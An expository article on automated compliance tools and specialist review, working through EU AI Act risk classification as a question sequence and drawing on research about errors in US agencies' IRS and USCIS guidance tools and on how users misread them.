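# Combining Automated Compliance Tools with Expert Review

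## How compliance tools turn law into answers

A compliance tool is software that tells users which legal duties apply to their situation. Tax authorities, regulators, advice charities and private firms publish such tools, mostly for people without a lawyer at hand, such as someone filing a first tax return or an engineer whose product may fall under a new regulation. Much of the demand comes from the price of legal advice. The vendor AiActs, on its page *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, estimates that a legal audit under the European Union's AI law costs €10,000 to €50,000, though it sells the alternative and so has reasons to quote a high figure. Critics object that software misses nuances that affect how the law applies. The usual remedy is to add a specialist, a person with expertise in the relevant law who interprets, checks or replaces the tool's answer. How much a specialist can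 correct depends on how the tool reaches its answer and the stage at which the specialist gets involved.

### Rule-based tools

A rule-based tool follows fixed questions and if-then rules that people wrote. Its makers split the legal text into conditions and turn each condition that can change the outcome into a question with a closed set of answers, usually yes or no, or a list of options. Each answer determines the next question, and every path ends in a prewritten result.

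Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, for example, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment (a check that the product meets the legal requirements) before sale. A drafter can write these conditions as two yes/no questions and have the tool return "high-risk" if both answers are yes. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) instead combines both conditions in one question with a list of laws to tick, as part of a question tree for industrial staff.

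Even this involves some interpretation. The Act's definition of an AI system is about fifty words long, and the same team cut it to three short points. Most users will answer the short version, so in practice they will apply the team's reading of the law.

The same answers always produce the same result, and a lawyer can trace that result back through the questions to an article of the law. But the tool covers only the situations its drafters foresaw, and its rules stay the same until somebody rewrites them.

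### Language-model tools and hybrids

With a language-model tool, users describe their situation in their own words and a large language model generates the reply. The software often first searches a store of legal texts for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. Because nobody drafted the answer beforehand, users can mention facts that no questionnaire designer thought of and ask follow-up questions.

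The same freedom makes the answers harder to check. Two descriptions of the same facts may produce different answers, the search may return a superseded version of the law, and the model may skip a condition or cite a provision that does not exist. The model usually generates an explanation too, but that explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

Hybrid tools try to let users describe their situation freely while leaving the legal result to fixed rules. A model turns the user's account into proposed structured facts, such as "ranks job applicants: yes", and the rules derive the result from those facts. The user or a specialist can check the facts before the rules run, which is much easier than auditing a page of generated legal prose. AiActs describes a different design, in which a questionnaire feeds what the company calls a deterministic symbolic core (fixed rules)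 and the model's interpretation is separate from the main report. The model cannot alter the result in this design, but a reader may give its commentary the same weight.

All of these designs still require a decision about whether the facts fit a legal term. In a rule-based tool, the user makes that decision, often without noticing, by clicking yes or no, while in a language-model tool the model makes it.

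### The EU AI Act as a series of questions

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each category, so a company's first step in complying is risk classification, which means deciding which category a system belongs to and therefore which duties apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

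According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers are responsible for this classification, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. Mistakes can be expensive. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended text, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. A provider that classifies its system too cautiously pays for a compliance programme it does not need.

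Most duties fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A software house that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that runs the model is a deployer. Under Article 25, the bank can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own trademark on a high-risk system or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

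The classification can then run in this order:

| Step | Question | Provision | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it an AI system? | Art. 3(1) | If no, the Act does not apply |
| 2 | Is it within the Act's scope, and is the user a provider or a deployer? | Arts. 2 and 3 | Outside the scope, stop; otherwise the role decides which duties matter |
| 3 | Does it involve a prohibited practice? | Art. 5 | If yes, the prohibited sale or use is unlawful |
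| 4 | Is it a product, or a safety component of one, under the Annex I laws, and do those laws require third-party assessment? | Art. 6(1), Annex I | If yes, high-risk |
| 5 | Does Annex III list its intended use? | Art. 6(2), Annex III | If no, and step 4 was also no, not high-risk; go to step 8 |
| 6 | Does it profile people? | Art. 6(3) | If yes, high-risk without exception |
| 7 | Does it meet the conditions for exemption? | Art. 6(3) and (4) | If yes, not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it; if no, high-risk |
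| 8 | Does it talk to people, generate content, or read emotions or biometric traits? | Art. 50 | If yes, transparency duties apply on top of any earlier result |

**Steps 1 and 2.** The core of the Act's definition of an AI system is that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Commission stresses in its draft guidelines that plenty of software, including some automated decision-making, falls outside this definition. A rule-based compliance tool in which people wrote every rule would probably not be an AI system, while a language-model tool would be. According to the text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act covers providers anywhere who sell into the EU, as well as providers and deployers in other countries when people use a system's output in the EU. It excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security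 purposes, and systems developed solely for scientific research.

Social scoring is one of the eight practices banned in the original Article 5. *Digital Omnibus on AI* compares the list before and after the 2026 amendments, which brought the number to ten by adding AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. Those two bans took effect on 2 December 2026, so a questionnaire that uses the old list misses them. They are also hard to reduce to a yes-or-no question. A provider breaks them by marketing a system for generating such material, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system in order to make such material.

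**Step 4.** Annex I lists EU product laws, including the rules on medical devices. The hard term is "safety component", which since July 2026 has meant a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, performance or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I. High-risk AI in machinery keeps that classification, but most of its requirements will come through the machinery regulation. A tool that stops after classifying a system as high-risk would therefore leave a machine builder with the wrong list of duties.

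Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Annex III in full. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The entries are narrower than the headings. For example, the list includes creditworthiness checks on individuals but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

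A system on the list can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves the result of work that a human has already completed, it detects patterns or deviations in past decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review, or it does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

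Suppose a firm sells software that helps employers with job applications. Annex III lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications", so the answer at step 5 is yes. If the software only converts CVs into a uniform layout, the firm has a good case that this is a narrow procedural task. It must document its reasoning before launch and register the system, and the authorities can request the document. If the software scores applicants on how well they are likely to perform, it profiles them and is high-risk, even if the firm regards the score as only preparation for a human decision. The profiling question can fit on one line of a questionnaire, but answering it correctly takes some knowledge of data protection law.

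Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* sets out Article 50, which divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deep fakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

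The Commission and legal scholar Gil Gasiola disagree on whether these duties form a separate risk level. The Commission depicts the Act as a pyramid with four levels, and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) still count transparency risk as one of four categories. In *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), Gasiola argues that the pyramid distorts the law. In Gasiola's view, the transparency duties run in parallel to the risk levels, and systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption form a level that the pyramid omits, because they have their own rules. Gasiola's reading fits the text better, and it affects how compliance software should classify systems. If the job-application firm added a chatbot that interviews candidates, its product would then be both high-risk and subject to Article 50, and a tool that can return only one label would classify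 it wrongly.

Most of the table relies on the concept of a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Commission interprets this strictly in the draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service will not help if the marketing promotes them. A user who honestly clicks "not intended for recruitment" may therefore be giving an answer that the company's brochure contradicts.

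The duties also start at different times. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and Article 50 since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

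### Information, advice and the people around the tool

Legal information describes what the law provides for anyone in a given position, while legal advice applies the law to one person's facts. Many countries reserve some or all legal advice to qualified professionals, and advisers commonly owe their clients a duty of care that the publisher of a leaflet does not. This is why so many compliance tools carry a notice that they offer information and not legal advice. But these tools collect the facts of a single case and return a result about that case, which looks like advice, while the operator accepts responsibility only for information. A user who has just read "your system is not high-risk" has little reason to notice the difference.

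A specialist is anyone who knows the relevant law, whether a lawyer, a tax adviser, a trained debt adviser at a charity or an official on a regulator's help desk. An engineer who knows only the product does not qualify, though the specialist may well need an engineer's help. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that classification under the AI Act takes legal, technical and domain knowledge, and that few people have all three.

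A person can step in at four points in the process. Specialists can write or check the rules before launch, as two legal experts did for the question tree by Schnitzer and colleagues. Every user benefits from their care but is also exposed to their mistakes. Someone can also help the user supply the facts, for instance by explaining what "profiling" means before the user clicks "no". This catches input errors that would lead to a wrong result even if the rules were perfect.

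In specialist review, a specialist checks the tool's answer before or after the user receives it. The reviewer's findings depend heavily on the material they have. With only the ticked boxes, they can spot a wrong inference but will struggle to spot a fact that no box covered. In referral, the specialist takes over the whole case, either because the user asks for this or because the tool flags the case.

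The term "human in the loop" properly covers only arrangements in which a person must act before the automated output takes effect, though people often use it for any of these arrangements. An optional help desk, such as the Commission's own, is a weaker arrangement. *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) describes an online Compliance Checker and, next to it, a form for sending questions to a team of experts. The user decides whether to write to them, and so has to recognise that the case is doubtful.

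## Why fixed questions can miss what the law depends on

People who object that questionnaires miss legal nuance usually make several claims: legal terms have imprecise boundaries, users must apply those terms to their own facts, exceptions multiply the questions, a plain answer hides uncertainty, and the law changes after the tool's launch. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and several also apply to human advisers.

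### Open texture

A legal term has open texture if its wording leaves some cases unsettled. The standard example, from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases. Nobody can deduce the result in a debatable case from the rule, so somebody has to decide, usually by asking what the rule is for. Hart later argued that open texture is unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have no settled aim for the ones they never imagined.

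The legal theorist Lon Fuller replied in the same year with a case that is awkward for compliance tools. Some residents want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle under any definition, so a questionnaire would return "forbidden" without flagging any doubt, even though the rule's drafters were almost certainly not thinking of memorials. Better definitions shrink the zone Hart described, but they don't help with this case.

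Both problems are common in the AI Act. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission exempts software that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It treats as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and finds matching profiles for a shortlist. A CV database that lets recruiters filter by years of experience and lists the results by "best match" could fit either description. A lawyer would probably call it a shortlisting tool, because the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly and objects to software that ranks applicants. But the lawyer reaches that answer by weighing reasons, and a user who has to click yes or no may not notice that the question calls for judgment.

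This does not show that doubtful cases are common. Hart's theory depends on the settled core as much as on the fringe, and much compliance work falls within the core. A company whose model forecasts demand for spare parts can get through the Annex III list in a minute. We cannot determine from theory how many cases are this easy. The proportion of easy cases may be lower among people who use compliance tools, since a company with an obviously harmless product has less reason to look for a tool.

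### One product, two answers

Recruitment software is a good example for testing which of the eight questions from the previous section have doubtful answers. Suppose a firm's first product only sorts incoming CVs by file type, and a later version also ranks the candidates. The table applies the questions to both versions, assuming that the firm sells them in the EU under its own name.

| Question | Sorting by file type | Ranking candidates | What the answer takes |
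|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI system? | Yes if a trained model recognises the documents; probably not if a fixed rule reads the file extension | Yes if a model learned the ranking; doubtful if people set the points for each criterion | **Judgement** for both |
| 2. Scope and role? | In scope, provider | In scope, provider | Routine |
| 3. Prohibited practice? | No | No | Routine |
| 4. Annex I product? | No | No | Routine |
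| 5. Annex III use? | Arguable | Yes | **Judgement** for sorting |
| 6. Profiling? | No | Yes | Knowledge of data protection law |
| 7. Exempt under Article 6(3)? | Yes | No | **Judgement** for sorting |
| 8. Transparency duties? | No | No | Routine |
| Result | Not high-risk, but the firm may have to document and register it | High-risk | |

The harmless product takes more judgement to assess than the risky one. The hardest question is whether sorting files counts as a recruitment use at all, because file sorting resembles several tools that the European Commission treats differently. The Commission places automated emails that acknowledge applications and software that schedules interviews within the recruitment category, then exempts them. But it suggests that a tool that only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the category.

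The firm avoids the high-risk requirements either way, but it must document and register the exempt system only if sorting falls within the category. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. A firm that clicks "no" at question 5 will never reach the question that leads to the registration instruction.

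The firm's written assessment also has to name the exemption condition it relies on, and the draft does not help the firm choose one. It describes organising CVs as a "narrow procedural task", which is point (a) of Article 6(3), but cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Elsewhere it treats converting file formats as preparatory. Both conditions can apply to work done before candidates are assessed, so the product is exempt either way, but a firm that copies the citation will record the wrong condition.

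Ranking is much clearer. The Commission classifies ranking tools as high-risk even where recruiters can override the scores, so it would not help the firm to argue that a recruiter makes the final decision. The firm might also sell the sorter and the ranker as separate modules and fill in the questionnaire once for each. But if the sorter's output feeds the ranking, the Commission treats the two as a single system and the sorter loses its exemption. A compliance tool whose questions don't cover what happens to the output will wrongly treat the sorter as exempt.

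### The user has to classify the facts

The user of a rule-based tool must make all the judgements in the table. Critics conclude that the person least able to answer the hardest legal question has to answer it, and they are right about some questions.

Emotion recognition is a difficult example. The Act bans most systems that infer emotions in the workplace, but only if they use biometric data. The European Commission interprets this to include the rhythm of someone's typing but not the tone of the text they typed. A firm whose ranking software scores the enthusiasm in cover letters could truthfully answer yes to "Does your system infer emotions?" and be wrongly told that its product is illegal.

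A better questionnaire would ask about facts the user knows. "Does the software give applicants a score, a rank or a label?" is much easier to answer than "Does it profile natural persons?", and an engineer can answer it more reliably than most lawyers. The specialist who drafts the question then makes the legal judgement once for all users. This answers much of the criticism, but it does not work for facts the drafter failed to foresee. It also makes questionnaires longer, since one legal term may need several factual questions.

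Language-model tools let users describe their situation in their own words instead of answering fixed questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, doubt that these tools help people without lawyers as much as the models' test scores suggest. The scores come from legal benchmarks, in which experts have already put the facts in a sensible order, removed irrelevant ones, and made the legal issue explicit. Lou and Shin therefore regard the scores as an upper bound on how well the models perform with lay users, who may obscure the decisive fact in a long narrative, leave it out, or start from a popular misconception about the law.

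Their best evidence about lay users comes from an earlier experiment with a mock online court portal, in which lay people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The lay people reported the legally relevant details less effectively. Retired judges, who did not know who had written which claim, rated the lay drafts lower overall, though there were outliers in both directions.

Lou and Shin's new experiment is more limited. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law-school exam questions, and gave distorted versions to three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini). Some versions had a typo every two, three or four words. Others had sentences about beautiful scenery added around the question or between its parts. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. But these models were far behind the best ones of 2026,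 and few people make typos that often.

The experiment also never removed a relevant fact, and missing facts are the failure that matters most in compliance. For evidence on this, Lou and Shin rely on Yang and colleagues, who found that models silently filled in missing details and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. A fixed questionnaire does better here because every user is asked for each fact the drafters thought relevant.

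### Exceptions and overlapping laws

Every exception adds at least one question, and every yes-or-no question can double the number of paths through a tool. Take the Article 6(3) exemption, with its four alternative conditions (A, B, C and D) and its bar on profiling (P). The European Commission adds that the system must not be part of a larger one that materially influences decisions about individuals (S). Six yes-or-no questions give 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. But one line captures the rule:

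exempt = (A or B or C or D) and not P and not S

Fifteen of the 64 sets satisfy it, and a computer can check them all instantly. So the number of branches is a weak argument against rule-based tools. That argument applies mainly to questionnaires that people build by hand as trees, where each branch needs its own copy of the later questions.

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the statute into the programming language Prolog. The program could determine whether someone was a British citizen from their birth and parentage. It could also handle presumptions. For example, the Act treats an abandoned newborn found in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise, and the program could draw that conclusion and withdraw it if contrary evidence appeared.

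The Act also has vague conditions, such as "good character", which the team left undefined. The program could ask the user whether such a condition was met, or give a conditional answer, such as "this person is a citizen if they are of good character". Conditional answers deserve more attention because they let a rule-based tool state exactly which point it cannot decide. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), Philip Leith objected that the whole approach assumed the text contains clear rules, when in practice their meaning depends on how courts and officials apply them. That is a fair objection to a program that claims to settle such points, but it applies much less to one that leaves them open.

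For the AI Act, Gil Gasiola proposes a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which separate paths can lead to the same next question. This avoids the duplicated branches of a tree. The diagram can also include exceptions to the prohibited practices, both those that balance competing interests and those for practices that pose no excessive risk. But Gasiola notes that the Act mixes general risk assessments, which lawmakers made in advance, with concrete ones that each company must make for its own product. The company still has to make those concrete assessments, although the diagram puts them in the right order.

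The people who write the rules also have to interpret the law, and their interpretations differ. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (Witt, Huggins, Governatori and colleagues, 2021), legally trained people encoded Australian legislation over two weeks. Their rules were more alike when they had agreed on the key legal terms beforehand, but they still made different interpretive choices.

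An experiment with a simpler law produced even wider differences. Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, asked 52 programmers without legal training to automate the enforcement of speed limits. They all used the same speed readings from one hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. One subgroup received a specification that had passed a legal review, and its results varied less but still differed. A speed limit is about as precise as law gets, so a tool for the AI Act must contain many more choices about how to interpret the law. The results also suggest that a specialist can help by reviewing the tool's specification before any user sees the tool.

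Supporters of "rules as code" instead want governments to publish an official coded version of each law alongside the legal text, so that private toolmakers no longer have to produce competing readings. Drafting the two together might also expose gaps before a law passes. An official version would make the tools consistent, but a mistake in it would affect everyone who uses them.

Overlapping laws are a bigger problem than exceptions, because a tool usually covers only one law. The European Commission warns that operators of exempt systems may still have duties under other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law. The file sorter handles applicants' personal data however the AI Act classifies it. The result "not high-risk" is correct but covers only the AI Act, and a busy manager may well read it as permission to go ahead.

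### Simplexity

In *Simplexity*, the legal scholars Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for clear, simple official explanations of the law that neither point out its complexity nor reduce it by changing the law. In their view, automated guidance inherently relies on simplexity because legislators write complicated statutes with errors and ambiguities, agencies have to explain these statutes to the public, and people expect an online tool to be even simpler than a written guide. Their evidence comes from their research on US agencies.

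The EU offers another example. On its public page about the AI Act, the European Commission lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" among the high-risk uses. The maker of our file sorter would take this to include its product, although the Commission's draft guidelines suggest otherwise. The short description is accurate for most CV-sorting software, because most of it sorts people rather than files. But it is wrong for unusual products like this one, and it doesn't indicate that there are exceptions.

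Specialists simplify as well. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft guidelines from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reduces the employment rules to two principles. A system that materially influences decisions about someone's career prospects, livelihood or rights is "likely high-risk". One that is purely logistical, informational or retrospective is likely "outside scope or eligible for the filter" (the Article 6(3) exemption). The second principle combines two results that differ on documentation and registration, and the file sorter is hard to classify on that point. But the briefing qualifies both principles with "likely" and goes on to discuss the details. A tool could also explain which answer was doubtful and why, so simplexity results more from toolmakers' habits than from the limits of the technology.

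An alternative is to simplify the law itself, which EU lawmakers tried in the 2026 Digital Omnibus with modest results. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, lists the narrower definition of "safety component" among eight changes that companies should prioritise. Fewer products will count as high-risk, which makes compliance simpler for their makers. But the test is now longer, and a questionnaire has to cover a definition, an exclusion and an exception to the exclusion.

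### Rules that go out of date

The Omnibus also shows how quickly a correct tool can become wrong. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It moved that date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and delayed the date for Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. A tool that gave our recruitment firm a deadline of 2 August 2026 was correct on 23 July, but a week later that deadline was sixteen months too early. Working to a deadline that is too early costs money but breaks no law, so it is a much less serious error than missing the two new prohibitions.

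The Commission published its proposal in November 2025, which gave toolmakers some warning. But tools updated early to match the proposal would also have been wrong, because lawmakers changed it. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but lawmakers set fixed dates instead. They also rejected the plan to end registration for exempt systems.

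Changing two dates is not enough either. Orrick notes that Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 will face the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A tool therefore needs questions about when the product reached the market and whether it has changed since. The European Commission's May draft mentioned the postponement but still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, so a toolmaker who relied on it would have copied an outdated date.

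Whoever maintains a compliance tool has to check the regulation itself rather than rely on law firms' summaries, which can conflict. Paul, Weiss and Orrick both describe a new mechanism that can switch off requirements of the AI Act where the law for a particular sector already has equivalent ones. Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission will do this through delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Orrick describes implementing acts, plus a delegated act to clarify the rules by 2 August 2028. These are different legal instruments with different deadlines.

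More changes are on the way:

- **Technical standards.** Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards benefit from a presumption that they comply. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on quality management, was out by October 2026.
- **Impact assessments.** Some deployers must assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027 and plans to turn the final version into an automated tool.
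- **The high-risk list.** The European Commission reviews Annex III every year. Under certain conditions it can add or remove uses, and it can also change the conditions for exemption.

A specialist's knowledge and a language model's training data also go out of date, so this may not be an argument against fixed rules in particular. A rule-based tool is arguably the easiest of the three to correct, since an editor can find the rule that depends on an amended article, change it once, and give every later user the new answer. But somebody has to pay for monitoring changes in the law, and users who received the old answer will keep relying on it unless the operator kept their contact details and can notify them.

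The classification guidelines are also still unsettled. datalawgy (2026) points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission was supposed to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out only on 19 May. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December they still appear to be a draft, so the exemption for organising CVs, the rule on combined systems and the line between searching and shortlisting could all change. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasoning well. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, however. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret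 the Act authoritatively, and it could reject a classification that followed the guidelines exactly.

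## How official tools' answers compare with the law

Researchers can test these criticisms by running a case through a tool and checking the answer against statutes, rulings and court decisions. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky did this for the US federal government, in research that ran from 2019 to 2023 and looked at every federal agency (*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, 2025).

For their 2023 article *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky surveyed government agencies' tools, which ranged from search boxes to virtual assistants, and did detailed legal research on two of the most advanced. Emma, the chatbot of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, matches a typed question to a topic and shows a prewritten answer with links. The Interactive Tax Assistant, run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is rule-based.

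In autumn 2021 they also held ten interviews with officials at these two agencies, the federal student aid office, and an agency that helps others build such tools. They did not interview users.

### Why officials trusted their tools

Officials were very confident in the tools' accuracy. Agency staff had vetted every answer, so one official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". On this view, the worst a tool could do was correctly answer a question the user hadn't asked. The agencies mostly measured usability, for example by surveying users or counting how often a chatbot replied "I don't know". They did little to check how well the answers matched the law.

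Vetting catches false statements, but it can't catch a true statement that misleads a particular user. Suppose a permanent resident asks Emma whether they can leave the country for eight months to care for a relative. Emma's answer was, correctly, that absences of less than a year usually do not affect permanent residence. But an absence of between six months and a year normally interrupts the five years of continuous residence needed for citizenship, unless the applicant can show otherwise. Users could reach this warning from Emma's answer, but only through a second link that did not look important. An immigration lawyer would probably have asked about citizenship.

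The agency reported that Emma had a 93% success rate in English and said it gave fewer "I don't know" replies than before. Emma's answer about the eight months abroad would presumably count as a success.

Some officials also believed that users did not really rely on the tools, since anyone taking a legal position would still have to file a form. One official confirmed that their agency's tool carried no general disclaimer. None of the agencies published an archive of old answers, so users who acted on an earlier version may struggle to prove what answer they received.

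### An employee asks about an MBA

The IRS built the first version of its tool in 2008 for its telephone staff, who had been giving callers inconsistent answers. The public version followed in 2010 and covered 55 topics by January 2021. IRS officials estimated that it received over two and a half million visits in a normal year. It handles simple questions well. In April 2020, for example, it correctly gave the filing deadline as 15 July, after the government had extended it because of the pandemic.

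Blank and Osofsky's best-known example concerns the cost of a Master of Business Administration (MBA). In the version in their 2025 book, which Cauble (2025) discusses in *Exceptional Cases*, a recent graduate has just started work at a large company and can probably afford an MBA only if the cost is tax-deductible. The tool asks whether the expense relates to "a trade or business or employment already established" when the course began. The graduate already has the job and clicks yes. After more questions, the tool answers that the cost is deductible, but further down it adds that under a 2017 tax law "employee educational expenses are no longer deductible".

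The added sentence reverses the main result. The graduate is an employee and cannot deduct anything, but someone who reads only the main result will believe a deduction is allowed. A tool that separated employees from the self-employed could have told this user clearly that it is not.

The graduate's "yes" is also doubtful, because it is legally unclear whether a person who has only just started work has an "already established" trade or business. Blank and Osofsky's 2023 article concentrates on the case law, using the example of a car salesman who wants an MBA to become a manager. Courts allowed deductions for MBA costs in 1977 and 2005 but refused them in 1983 and 1988. The tool gave the salesman a firm yes, though none of its questions covered why he wanted the degree. This criticism is fair, but the misplaced sentence about employees is a more serious fault because it affects every employee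 who asks, not only the borderline cases.

Other errors in the user's favour involve medical costs. According to the tool, artificial teeth are deductible. It lists no conditions, but the statute excludes cosmetic procedures unless they correct a deformity resulting from a congenital abnormality, an injury or a disfiguring disease. An aspiring model who gets artificial teeth to look better and follows the tool would claim a deduction that the law does not allow.

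Errors can also cost users money. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a student wins a university swimming scholarship. The offer letter requires her to stay eligible for competitions, which includes meeting health requirements, and says she may have to help with fundraising. The tool asks how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform. Her parents choose "All", and the tool tells them the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university does not cancel it when the student cannot take part. The tool never asks whether the university would cancel hers. The scholarship might still be taxable, since the health requirement might let the university withdraw the money after an injury, and Blank and Osofsky say only that the tool's answer may be wrong.

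They suspect that the IRS knowingly accepts some of these errors. The tool denied a deduction for a home health aide to a user whose unusual circumstances might have justified one, and they think the IRS preferred an answer that is right for most people. Cauble, a tax law professor, sees exceptional cases as the central weakness of automated guidance. People with good advisers will realise that the standard answer does not fit them, but others may not. She also points out that the decisive questions often use ordinary-looking words, such as "services" or "trade or business", that have a technical legal meaning. She suggests that the IRS reconsider whether its tool should cover such topics at all.

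These cases don't show how often real users get a wrong answer, because Blank and Osofsky picked them to expose gaps and describe them as examples. If most visits to the tax tool are about filing deadlines, the error rate might be very low. Measuring it would require a specialist to check a sample of real sessions. Auditors have published accuracy rates for the IRS telephone helpline. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble 2026) cites rates of about 90% to 96% for the years it lists between 2008 and 2019.

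### Who comes away with the wrong answer

A misleading answer does harm only if people believe it. Cauble (2026) tested whether they do in an October 2023 online survey of US adults, with 2,191 participants after she removed inattentive ones. Each read about a taxpayer called Alice in one of four situations, along with either real IRS guidance, taken from a publication or the Interactive Tax Assistant, or an invented helpline call based on the Assistant's questions. The table leaves out the calls because real callers could have asked for clarification.

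| Alice's situation | Likely legal position | Concluded the opposite after reading the publication | Concluded the opposite after using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a refrigerator in a raffle and has it sent to a friend | Taxable | 43% | 29% |
| Gets artificial teeth to improve her appearance | Not deductible | 47% | 91% |
| Has her teeth whitened after chemotherapy discoloured them | Possibly deductible | 78% | 95% |
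| Travels to escape wildfire smoke on her doctor's advice | Possibly deductible | 77% | 53% |

All four differences between the publication and the tool are statistically significant, but some favor the publication and others the tool. The tool leaves out or plays down exceptions, which helps users to whom they don't apply. For example, the IRS says in both that people who refuse a prize need not report it as income. Many readers of the publication wrongly applied this to Alice, who had legally accepted her prize, a refrigerator, by deciding where it should go. The tool puts the statement below its main answer, "taxable", and misled fewer people.

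On artificial teeth, the tool omits essential information that the publication gives in a separate passage on cosmetic procedures. Nearly half of the publication's readers still got the answer wrong. Many reasoned that the specific section on artificial teeth must override the general one on cosmetic surgery. They were not being careless, since lawyers use the same principle to interpret contracts.

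Some people reached the more favourable answer about the trip by misunderstanding the tool, so the result is less of a success for the tool than it appears. According to the publication, a doctor's advice is not enough to make a trip for general health deductible. The tool turns this warning into a question, and answering "yes" rules out the deduction. Fourteen people answered yes, read that the trip was not deductible, and still concluded that it was. One explained that Alice qualified because they had been able to answer yes to the questions.

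Participants who were wrong, or possibly wrong, were about as confident as those who were right. Depending on the group, 53% to 75% of them were very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of those who were right. This is a problem for any service that relies on users to decide when they need a specialist, because the people who most need one may feel no doubt. Having a university degree made no significant difference to the error rate.

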